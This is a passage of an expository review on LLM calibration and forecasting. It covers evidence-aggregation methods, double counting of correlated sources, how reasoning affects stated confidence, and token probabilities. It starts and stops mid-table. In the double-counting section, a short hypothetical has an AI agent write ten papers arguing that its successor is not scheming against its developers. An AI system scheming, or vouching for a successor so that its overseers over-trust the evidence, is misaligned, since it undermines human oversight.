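| Model | Brier, direct | Brier, LEAP | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
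| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 | 63% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.274 | 0.210 | 65% | 69% |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 | 63% | 71% |

LEAP improved accuracy for every model and the Brier score for three of the five. But the direct forecasts were a weak baseline. This version of the Brier score averages the squared error over the options, so splitting the probability evenly among them never scores worse than 0.25. Three of the direct forecasts did worse than that, so they were badly overconfident. Some of LEAP's advantage may come from more cautious numbers, and the researchers did not test direct forecasts scaled back towards an even split. Caution can't explain the gain in accuracy, though, because scaling back a forecast leaves its top option unchanged.

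Fewer than half of the 347 questions were forecasts. The rest were about facts that a web search could find, and one good passage may be enough to answer each of them.

For 60 of the questions, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and gave the direct forecast extra help, using GPT-5.4 mini throughout:

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.269 | 0.184 |
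| Direct forecast with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without repeated ratings | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Full LEAP used about twice as many tokens as a single direct forecast. Averaging two answers used about as many tokens as full LEAP but scored much worse. Without repeated ratings, LEAP used about as many tokens as one direct forecast and still beat it. The prior mattered most, since LEAP without it did worse than a direct forecast. Grouping evidence by source also mattered a good deal for calibration, although an expected calibration error (ECE) computed from 60 questions is imprecise.

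### Double counting

People also tend to treat agreement between sources as independent confirmation, even when the sources overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and cites several experiments that found it.

The mistake grows with the number of items. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI oversight, in which an AI agent writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Suppose each paper on its own would halve the odds of scheming. Ten independent papers would then lower the probability from 50% to 0.1%. But the papers come from one agent and may share its errors.

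Clemen and Winkler showed that k measurements whose errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten papers are worth only 2.7 independent ones, and the probability of scheming falls to about 13%, rather than the 0.1% it would reach if the papers were independent.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models make this adjustment themselves. The models had to estimate the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied how strongly the errors of one source's reports were correlated. The prompt disclosed all of this, so each problem had an exact answer. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how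 much weight one of the models gave them:

| Correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku gave three identical reports nearly the weight of three independent ones. Two open models gave them even more weight, with Qwen 2.5 32B treating them as 3.4 independent reports and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the prior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always gave the exact answer when the prompt included numbers for the dependence. They did so much less often when it described the dependence only in words, but the exact answer can't be computed from that prompt.

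Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once by using only its earliest report. This nearly eliminated Haiku's error when reports from one source were copies, but when the reports were independent, it made Haiku, Opus and Sol worse because they discarded good evidence. The expected Brier score rose by 0.044 for Opus and Sol. LEAP's rule of keeping one passage per source is likewise right for copies but discards whatever a second report from the same source adds.

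Models can weigh the same evidence differently depending on how it is divided into items. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave small open models 160 words of evidence from one document, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting it raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order were the same. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

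Part of this effect came from the extra headers and labels around four records. When layout and length were held equal, splitting still raised the probability in every comparison, but by at most 13 points. The effect also varies more than these averages suggest. In a test with four rewritten accounts of the same facts about a fictional product, splitting them raised the probability by 27 points in Phi-4-mini and lowered it by 4 in Mistral 7B.

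Models that read everything together can therefore double-count evidence too. A formula makes the problem easier to see and correct, but only if someone knows which items share a source. In LEAP, the model has to work this out from one passage at a time, and two articles based on the same unnamed official may look unrelated. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the sources from the text alone if the same text could have come from either one source or several. Claims about sources can also mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that a claimed source changes the weight of a message even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim.

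### Errors in the ratings and missing context

The formula's answer is only as accurate as the likelihood ratios. If a model rates six items at 3 when each should be 2, the final odds are about 11 times too high. LEAP's fixed table prevents extreme ratios, but it also gives the same basic ratio to every passage with the same label, even when the passages differ greatly in strength.

An isolated passage is also easy to misread. Chen and colleagues asked the model for Apple's highest share price on a certain day. An article mentioned an analyst's long-term target of $190, and the model recorded this as evidence of that day's price, although the shares had recently traded at around $250. A filter rejected the number because it was too far from recent prices. LEAP has no such filter for questions without a numerical history.

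Sometimes the meaning of one item depends on another. In the earlier example, a log entry raised the investigator's probability of an attacker from 20% to 60%. A second document then shows that a technician was scheduled to work on the account that night. The schedule alone is almost no evidence about attackers, so a model that sees only the schedule would give it a ratio of 1, and the computed probability would stay at 60%. But the schedule provides an innocent explanation for the log entry, so the probability should return to about 20%.

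### A written belief state

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that keeps this context. The model searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it writes an updated belief state, which contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open, and explains why its belief changed. Despite the title, the model writes each new probability itself instead of computing it with a formula. It does so with its earlier beliefs and the evidence in its context, so this is a form of running update.

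In one run, a model forecast whether WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It lowered its forecast from 50% to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 65% when it found the US president's executive order, and stayed there through several searches. Just before submitting, it inferred from facts it had already found that the site used static maps that someone would have to redraw, and cut its forecast to 28%. The site did not make the change in time. A formula that adds up separate ratings could not have made the revision to 28%, because there was no new evidence to rate.

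Murphy compared this system with a version that had no belief state and just added each search result to the prompt. In the first version of the paper, removing the belief state lowered the Brier Index by 5.1 points, more than removing web search did. In a later revision, which calculated the index differently, the belief state added 3.0 and 2.0 points for two Gemini models and nothing for GPT-5.4. The comparison comes close to testing the effect of a visible record of past estimates, but removing the belief state removes the evidence summaries as well as the probabilities, so either could be responsible for the gain.

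A version that ran five searches at once and then reasoned over all the results scored 7.7 points lower than the full system. Almost all of this gap came from questions about data series. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, it scored 86.3, against 87.0 for the full system. This version could not use one result to choose the next search, so reading all the results together may not have caused the lower score.

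Murphy also tested separate ratings directly, by replaying the evidence for 80 questions. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event happened, and again if it did not. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and used their ratio as the likelihood ratio. Asking the model for the logarithm of the ratio itself worked worse, and its answers often had the wrong sign.

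| Method | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Written belief state | 70.4 | 0.088 |
| Ratings that took earlier evidence into account | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of each set of results alone | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Prior only | 63.1 | 0.136 |

The middle rows show the best result of each kind, after Murphy chose what fraction of each log-ratio to count. For the isolated ratings, the best fraction was 5%, so they were almost useless.

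This seems to contradict LEAP's results, but the tests differed in several ways. The baseline in LEAP was a direct forecast from one prompt, while Murphy's was a system with working notes. LEAP rated individual passages, and many of its questions had answers that a passage could state outright. Murphy's model rated whole batches of search results, averaging about 7,600 characters, for events that had not yet happened. This rating model was also smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Murphy used for most forecasts. Rating evidence separately may therefore work well when a single passage is decisive, but poorly when the evidence is long and indirect.

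Showing the model earlier evidence when it rates a new item would recover some of the missing context and could reduce double counting. But it would also make the result depend on the order of the evidence again, which the formula was meant to prevent. The total would be the same in any order if the ratings were exact, but a model's ratings are not exact, and each would now depend on which items came before it.

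## Reasoning before giving the number

Writing down reasons before giving a probability can make people better calibrated or only more confident, depending on which reasons they write.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and state the probability that each answer they chose was right. People were usually overconfident. In the first experiment, they had to list reasons for and against both answers before choosing, and their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In the second, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing reasons against the chosen answer improved calibration, probably because people already look for support for the answer they prefer, so asking for more adds little.

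Explaining how something could happen also makes it seem more likely. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues had people read a patient's case history and explain how a later event in the patient's life might have happened. People then rated that event as more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second plausible outcome reduced this bias.

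These results suggest that a model that first writes out a case for one answer should become more confident without becoming more accurate, but that its confidence should move closer to its accuracy if it also looks for reasons the answer might be wrong. Reasoning may also improve a model's accuracy by letting it write out calculations. Few people can work out a forgotten fact by writing about it, but a model can often use twenty lines of working to solve an equation that it would get wrong in one line.

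### How one line of reasoning sharpens an answer

Small random differences early in a model's reasoning can grow, because each sentence influences the next. Suppose a model that answers immediately would give a bill a 60% chance of passing. If it reasons first, one run may open with the bill's supporters, build on that for several paragraphs and end at 95%, while another may open with the opposition and end at 5%. This loss of spread in a model's answers after it has committed to one line of reasoning is called sharpening. The uncertainty then appears in the differences between runs instead of within each answer, so someone who runs the model only once can't see it.

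Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing, and the model ends at a forecast of 95% in six runs out of ten and 5% in the other four. Suppose also that the bill is just as likely to pass after a 5% run as after a 95% run.

| Forecast | Brier score if the bill passes | Brier score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.54 |
| 59%, the average of the runs | 0.1681 | 0.3481 | 0.24 |

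A single run has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The average over runs scores 0.24, the best possible expected score for an event with a 60% chance.

The general rule, for runs that carry no information about the outcome, is:

expected score of one run = p(1 − p) + (average answer − p)² + variance between runs

Here the three terms are 0.24, 0.0001 and 0.194. Almost all the avoidable loss comes from the variance between runs, which averaging removes.

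Extreme answers can be good forecasts. If a model says 95% on some questions and 5% on others, and events happen as often as it says, its expected Brier score is only 0.0475, because it can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Such a model would mostly give the same answer when run repeatedly on the same question, so disagreement between runs suggests that the reasoning has added noise. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, since every run may make the same mistake.

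### Why reasoning can break calibration

Averaging helps less if the reasoning also shifts the average. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a theoretical reason to expect such a shift. They ask a model the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, rather than asking the model to state it. If 70% of the answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

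Their argument concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict text better by lowering the probability of every wording of its top answer. If this change is easy to learn, the model should learn it during training, which would remove the overconfidence.

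To make the correction, though, the model has to estimate from its first word how likely it is to reach each answer. That is easy if the whole answer is "Paris" but hard if the answer depends on a page of working that the model has not written yet. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for short answers from base models but not for answers after a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such easy improvements remain, but they prove only weaker versions of the claim that training finds these improvements.

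Their results fit the prediction. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, asking for a single word, a full sentence or a chain of thought. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in any of the three styles. So if six runs out of ten reach the same conclusion after reasoning, that conclusion may not have a 60% chance of being right.

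### Confidence before and after reasoning

Most experiments on reasoning measure a model's confidence in its own answer, rather than the probability of an outside event. For this kind of confidence, reasoning changes what the number is about. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two quantities:

- before reasoning, the probability that the model will answer correctly, given only the question
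- after reasoning, the probability that the answer it has just given is correct, given the question, the reasoning and the answer

If a model solves a certain equation in six attempts out of ten, its confidence that it will get the right answer should be 60% before an attempt. Afterwards, 95% might be right if it checked the result, and 5% if it ended in a contradiction. These are the same numbers as for the bill, but here the split between runs is correct, because each run produces its own answer and some of those answers are wrong. Whether a bill passes does not depend on what the model writes, so runs with the same evidence can't all be right if some put the chance of passing at 95% and others at 5%. Studies of confidence in answers therefore can't show by themselves what reasoning does to forecasts.

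Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence in several ways. In the cleanest comparison, one version stated its confidence before reasoning and another stated it after. Training rewarded both versions when their stated confidence matched the share of attempts at a problem that succeeded. The table shows results for 1,000 mathematics problems, and its last row shows how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

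| | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Brier score | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.114 |
| Correctly ordered pairs | 68% | 79% | 51% | 79% |

Asking for confidence before the attempt gives a better ECE, but the 30B model asked this way had learned its average success rate and could hardly tell hard problems from easy ones. It got 83% of the problems right, and its Brier score was almost exactly the 0.142 that a forecaster would get by saying 83% every time. Part of the advantage of asking afterwards comes from legitimate extra information, because the model can then see whether this particular attempt went well.

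The researchers propose asking for both numbers and training each on its own target. This method had the lowest ECE in both models, at 0.028 and 0.022, and put about 80% of pairs in the right order. They used these same mathematics problems to choose which stage of training to report, which biases the result in the method's favor. The method also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on tests of trivia and graduate-level science, which they did not use to make that choice.

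Comparing both numbers also shows how much the reasoning changed the model's confidence. On questions unlike those in its training, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was correct and lowered it by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, but they are so small that a reviewer would struggle to use them to spot errors.

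Asking for the number first can also harm the answer. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained small models to state the share of ten sampled answers that had been right. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 68.7% to 71.3% correct on school mathematics when it gave the number after the answer. Its accuracy fell below the original model's when the number came before the reasoning, and fell furthest when training did not penalize departures from the original model's way of reasoning. A number at the start becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so training on the number can change the reasoning too.

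### Reasoning on request and reasoning from training

Users can prompt any language model to think step by step, but reasoning models have learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought in which they try several approaches and check their work. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model received the same instructions to reason about the question, reason about its confidence, and pick one of ten confidence levels.

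The table shows three of the pairs on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions where reasoning does little for accuracy.

| Model family | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (R1 version) | 72% | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| GLM-4 | 81% | 82% | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 72% | 69% | 0.130 | 0.104 |

The reasoning versions were better calibrated even where they were no more accurate. The ordinary Qwen model gave 85% or 95% for more than four fifths of the questions. Its reasoning version used more of the scale but rarely went below 55%.

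Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published scores for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six sets. Two different models would not produce that by chance, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out either model makes the count 27 of 30, which supports the same conclusion. The possible error matters more for the comparison between Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, which would otherwise be the best evidence because both modes use the same model.

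Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at eleven points, from start to end, and made the model answer there. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they wrote, but the ordinary models did not. On the harder of two sets of factual questions, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best with no reasoning and worse by the end, so asking them to reason step by step made their stated confidence less useful.

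Prompting the ordinary models with three examples of a reasoning model's output, including its false starts and revisions, worked much better. On TriviaQA, this reduced GLM-4's ECE from 0.150 to 0.029, matching its reasoning version. The gains for the Qwen and EXAONE models were smaller. The benefit therefore seems to come from the way a model reasons, which a good prompt can sometimes produce without extra training.

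Training a model to reason does not guarantee good calibration, either. Finlay and colleagues included a comparison version that was rewarded only for correct answers, so it had nothing to gain by expressing doubt. On graduate-level science questions, its expected calibration error rose from 0.419 to 0.609 in the 7B model and from 0.248 to 0.400 in the 30B model. Its confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

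Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, show what a better reward can do. Their model reasons, answers and then states a confidence p. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence p equals q, the chance of being right, as with the Brier score. The q² term also rewards the model for being right more often. On factual questions, training lowered the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating the average success rate would have scored 0.23, so the trained model had learned to state higher confidence for answers that were more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues concluded from the model's internal activity that some of this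 information was already present before training but was not reflected in the stated number.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models reason by default, so users often choose only how much reasoning to allow. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated when they only had to retrieve knowledge, but poorly calibrated when questions needed expertise. They became more overconfident with more reasoning effort, especially on questions they got wrong.

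Confidence in wrong answers is a weak measure on its own. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, with 90% confidence in each of those errors. Extra effort also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the measure compares different sets of questions at low and high effort. These problems do not affect the overall rise in overconfidence that Mei and colleagues also report.

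Their study and Yoon's compare different things, which may explain why the results look opposed. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that reasoning learned in training helped. When they made reasoning models keep going by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished chain of thought, calibration did not reliably improve. Both studies are consistent with a benefit that comes early and then levels off or reverses.

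Mei and colleagues also had models review their own reasoning before giving a second confidence estimate. Some prompts only asked the models to assess their uncertainty, while others told them to look for flaws. Looking for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, much as considering reasons against an answer did for people, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A request for counterarguments is therefore worth testing on each model.

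Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, make the strongest claim that reasoning causes overconfidence. They propose that a model adopts a hypothesis in its first few tokens and then writes text that agrees with it, which raises the model's confidence without changing the chance that the hypothesis is right. Their experiment does not support this account of sharpening, although it is plausible.

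In one study, researchers wrote 47 trick questions and put them to two Llama models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was asked to answer directly or with brief, step-by-step or extensive reasoning. The larger model was tested only without reasoning, so every comparison between amounts of reasoning comes from the smaller one. Only 42% of the responses contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence estimate. Models may fail to give a number more often when they are unsure, and the failure rate may differ with the amount of reasoning.

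| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Brief | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Extensive | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

Even taken at face value, the reported ECE is lowest with the most reasoning. With no reasoning, the reported ECE is 0.044, but the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy is 49.3 points. That ECE is impossible if both figures cover the same responses. Positive and negative gaps do not cancel out in ECE, so it can't be smaller than the overall difference and must be at least 0.493.

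Overconfidence fell by half from no reasoning to extensive reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, because mean confidence rose by 3 points while accuracy rose by 28. The rise in accuracy also shows that the model was not locked into its first hypothesis on many questions. The model remained far too confident throughout, but it was already that confident before it wrote any reasoning.

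### Whether the written reasoning determines the number

A model could settle on a number before writing any reasoning. The reasoning would then look like an explanation but have no effect on the number. One way to test this is to change the reasoning and see whether the number changes.

Yoon and colleagues took finished chains of thought from the R1 version of Qwen, removed parts of them, and had the model state its answer and confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 for the more delicate edits and checked a sample by hand. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 72% and 73% in every version that included reasoning.

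| Reasoning text | ECE | Brier score | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 78% |
| Without the passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 76% |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.154 | 84% |
| Without alternatives and second thoughts | 0.161 | 0.179 | 73% |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.206 | 69% |

The reasoning text clearly affects the number the model gives. Removing the alternatives and second thoughts, which left only the steps that supported the final answer, made ECE slightly worse than with no reasoning. The human experiment had a very similar result, in that calibration improved when people gave reasons against their chosen answer but not when they gave reasons for it. The passage in which the model assessed its own confidence mattered much less than its reasoning about the question.

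Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" left the arguments largely unchanged, but the model became more confident and mostly answered 95% or 65%. So the number depends partly on the tone of the text as well as its content. The model still ranked its answers well, and its Brier score did not get worse, so a user could correct the numbers with data on past accuracy. But a change in a model's writing style could shift its risk estimates without any change in its view of the risk.

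In one example, researchers recorded the R1 model's answer and confidence after each word. The answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but the confidence changed with the written reasoning. It rose when the text mentioned that Cleisthenes had also created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out. Such tests show that the text influences the number, but the number may also have causes that don't appear in the text. An auditor who reads a convincing chain of thought therefore can't be sure the number would change if the main argument failed. Removing that argument and asking the model again tests this more directly.

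### Event forecasts

Forecasts are a harder test because a model can't work out by reasoning alone what will happen. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 questions from ForecastBench to four models that weren't trained to reason before answering (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5). All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared a control prompt, which asked for a probability between 0% and 100%, with 37 other prompts, many of which asked for some kind of reasoning. A negative change in the Brier score means a better forecast.

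| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| How many of 100 similar cases? | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Explain how it happened, then how it did not | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
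| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them, pick one | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

In the main analysis, only the two prompts that made forecasts worse, shown in the last two rows, had statistically significant effects. The step-by-step result would have been significant if it had been the only test, but with 37 comparisons some prompts will reach that level by chance. A simpler analysis, which ignores differences in question difficulty and model ability, showed significant gains for three prompts, including the two that refer to similar cases.

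The average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an improvement of 0.011 is about 5%. That is small, but it is about half of the 0.020 gap between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025. The true effect of step-by-step reasoning could plausibly range from almost nothing to twice this size. The experiment may also understate the effect, because the control prompt did not forbid reasoning.

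Listing pros and cons resembles the task that made people better calibrated, and explaining both outcomes resembles Hirt and Markman's remedy. These tasks reduce overconfidence in people, but the models' forecasts were already cautious under the control prompt. Both prompts had little effect, and they made the forecasts slightly less cautious by moving them further from 50%.

Step-by-step reasoning and the prompt to propose and pick an answer moved forecasts almost equally far from 50%, but their Brier scores differed by 0.044, so the harm depends on whether forecasts move in the right direction as well as how far they move. Under the Bayesian prompt, the model had to state a prior and update it on the details of the question. These models had no new evidence, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the calculation properly.

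A second study combined the more promising prompts, added others from earlier research and automatic prompt writers, and included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the prompts significantly improved the forecasts in the main analysis. One written by superforecasters made them worse by 0.023. It asked for odds, then new odds under several imagined conditions, and finally a percentage. A procedure that suits a skilled person may give a model more chances to make mistakes.

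All six models date from 2024 and had no access to search, so these small effects may not apply to a current system that reasons over fresh evidence. The results do suggest that general instructions to think harder add little when a model has no evidence beyond what it already knows.

### Everyday likelihoods

Some judgments require almost no working out. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, split 105 items from an existing test of common-sense reasoning into 210 pairs of short statements, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each second statement was, given the first, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models rated every pair 30 times.

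Models agreed with people about things that were very likely or very unlikely, but disagreed about those in between because the models rarely gave middling numbers. New groups of people reproduced the earlier ratings across the whole scale, so the middling human answers were not just noise. But the study can't show whether people or models were better calibrated, because questions such as how often crops perish in an unnamed drought have no known answer.

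For 30 of the pairs, the researchers compared low and high reasoning effort and found no significant difference in the median rating for any pair or model. Low effort still allowed some reasoning, with a limit of 512 tokens for two of the models against 4,096 at high effort, so the comparison does not show what would happen without any reasoning. With 30 ratings per pair, it could also have missed small shifts. The result differs from Mei's finding that confidence rises with effort, and the type of question may explain why. Further reasoning can seem to confirm the answer to a science problem, but it does not help a model judge whether the owner of a flat bicycle tyre pumped it up.

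The researchers read 100 of the models' chains of thought, and 90 described other things that could have happened, such as the owner taking the bicycle to a shop. Yet the final ratings avoided the middle of the scale. Considering an alternative in a trivia question can help a model rule it out or discover real doubt, but here the model can't rule the alternatives out, and mentioning them does not establish how much weight each should have.

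Averaging several runs would restore the middling answers if some runs gave a high number and others a low one, as in the example of the bill, but not if every run gave the same extreme number. It is unclear which happens. Kamath and colleagues report that models' ratings varied less between runs than people's ratings varied between individuals. However, their measure of variation can be low even when answers fall into two tight groups at opposite ends of the scale, so this finding does not rule out the first case.

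Real forecasts usually involve both things that can be worked out and things that nobody can know. Suppose a question asks whether a company will launch another rocket in the 24 days left in the year, and its launches have come at random about once every 60 days. The chance of at least one launch is 1 − e^(−24/60), or 33%. A model that answers immediately may give 50% or 70% because the company is in the news, and a few lines of arithmetic would improve its forecast. After that, only evidence about this launch, such as a permit or a failed engine test, could justify moving far from 33%. If the model has no such evidence and keeps reasoning until it reaches 90%, the extra reasoning has made the forecast worse.

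## One stated number, several candidate numbers, or token probabilities

The simplest way to get a number from a model is to take the one it writes, but that leaves out others it might have written. Asking for several candidate numbers, with a weight on each, shows some of them. But the model produces all the candidates in one answer, so each depends on those before it, and some models assign weights that don't add up to 100%. Token probabilities avoid rounding and sampling, but they measure how likely the model is to write an answer, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true.

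### Stated confidence in 2023 and since

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that training with human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, generally worsened the calibration of a Llama model's token probabilities. They then tested whether the probabilities assistants stated were better calibrated. Many companies did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4 on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

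| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a stated probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated probabilities were better calibrated on all three sets. Asking for four guesses improved calibration a lot on the two sets where GPT-4 was badly calibrated and slightly worsened it on trivia, where it was already good. Much of this gain came from reducing overconfidence, which a simple correction can also do. When Tian and colleagues rescaled the single-guess probabilities with one fitted number, the error fell to 0.084 on SciQ and 0.156 on TruthfulQA. The extra guesses also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

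*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that most stated numbers were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, possibly because the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Methods that used token probabilities gave the right answer more confidence than the wrong one in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 52.2% for stated numbers. Guessing would score 50%, so the stated numbers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though Xiong and colleagues describe the gap between the two methods as narrow.

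Newer reasoning models use more of the confidence scale than ordinary models do, but small models have not improved much. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. How stated confidence compares with token probabilities can also depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a multiple-choice exam in African languages and in English. The two measures were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was less well calibrated in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probabilities.

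### Several kinds of token probability

Researchers use the term "token probability" for several quantities. One is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is 0.36. The geometric mean of the token probabilities, which does not penalise long answers, is 0.6. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another quantity, calculated by showing the model its answer, asking whether the answer is true, and dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

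It is also possible to look behind a stated number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model begins to write its confidence as "0." and the researchers read the probability of each possible next digit. They then average the digits, using the middle of each range:

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If a model's output layer puts a probability of 0.5 on "8" as the first digit, 0.3 on "9" and 0.2 on "6", the average forecast is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.84. A second model might put 0.6 on "8" and 0.4 on "3". Both would most likely write a number in the eighties, but the second model's average is 0.65.

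Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed how much the probability a model assigns to the words of an answer depends on the text before it. They collected answers and stated probabilities from five open models on four sets of questions. They then kept each answer fixed and measured the geometric mean of its token probabilities in different contexts, including the question alone and the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right.

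| Confidence score | ECE | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 70% |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 57% |
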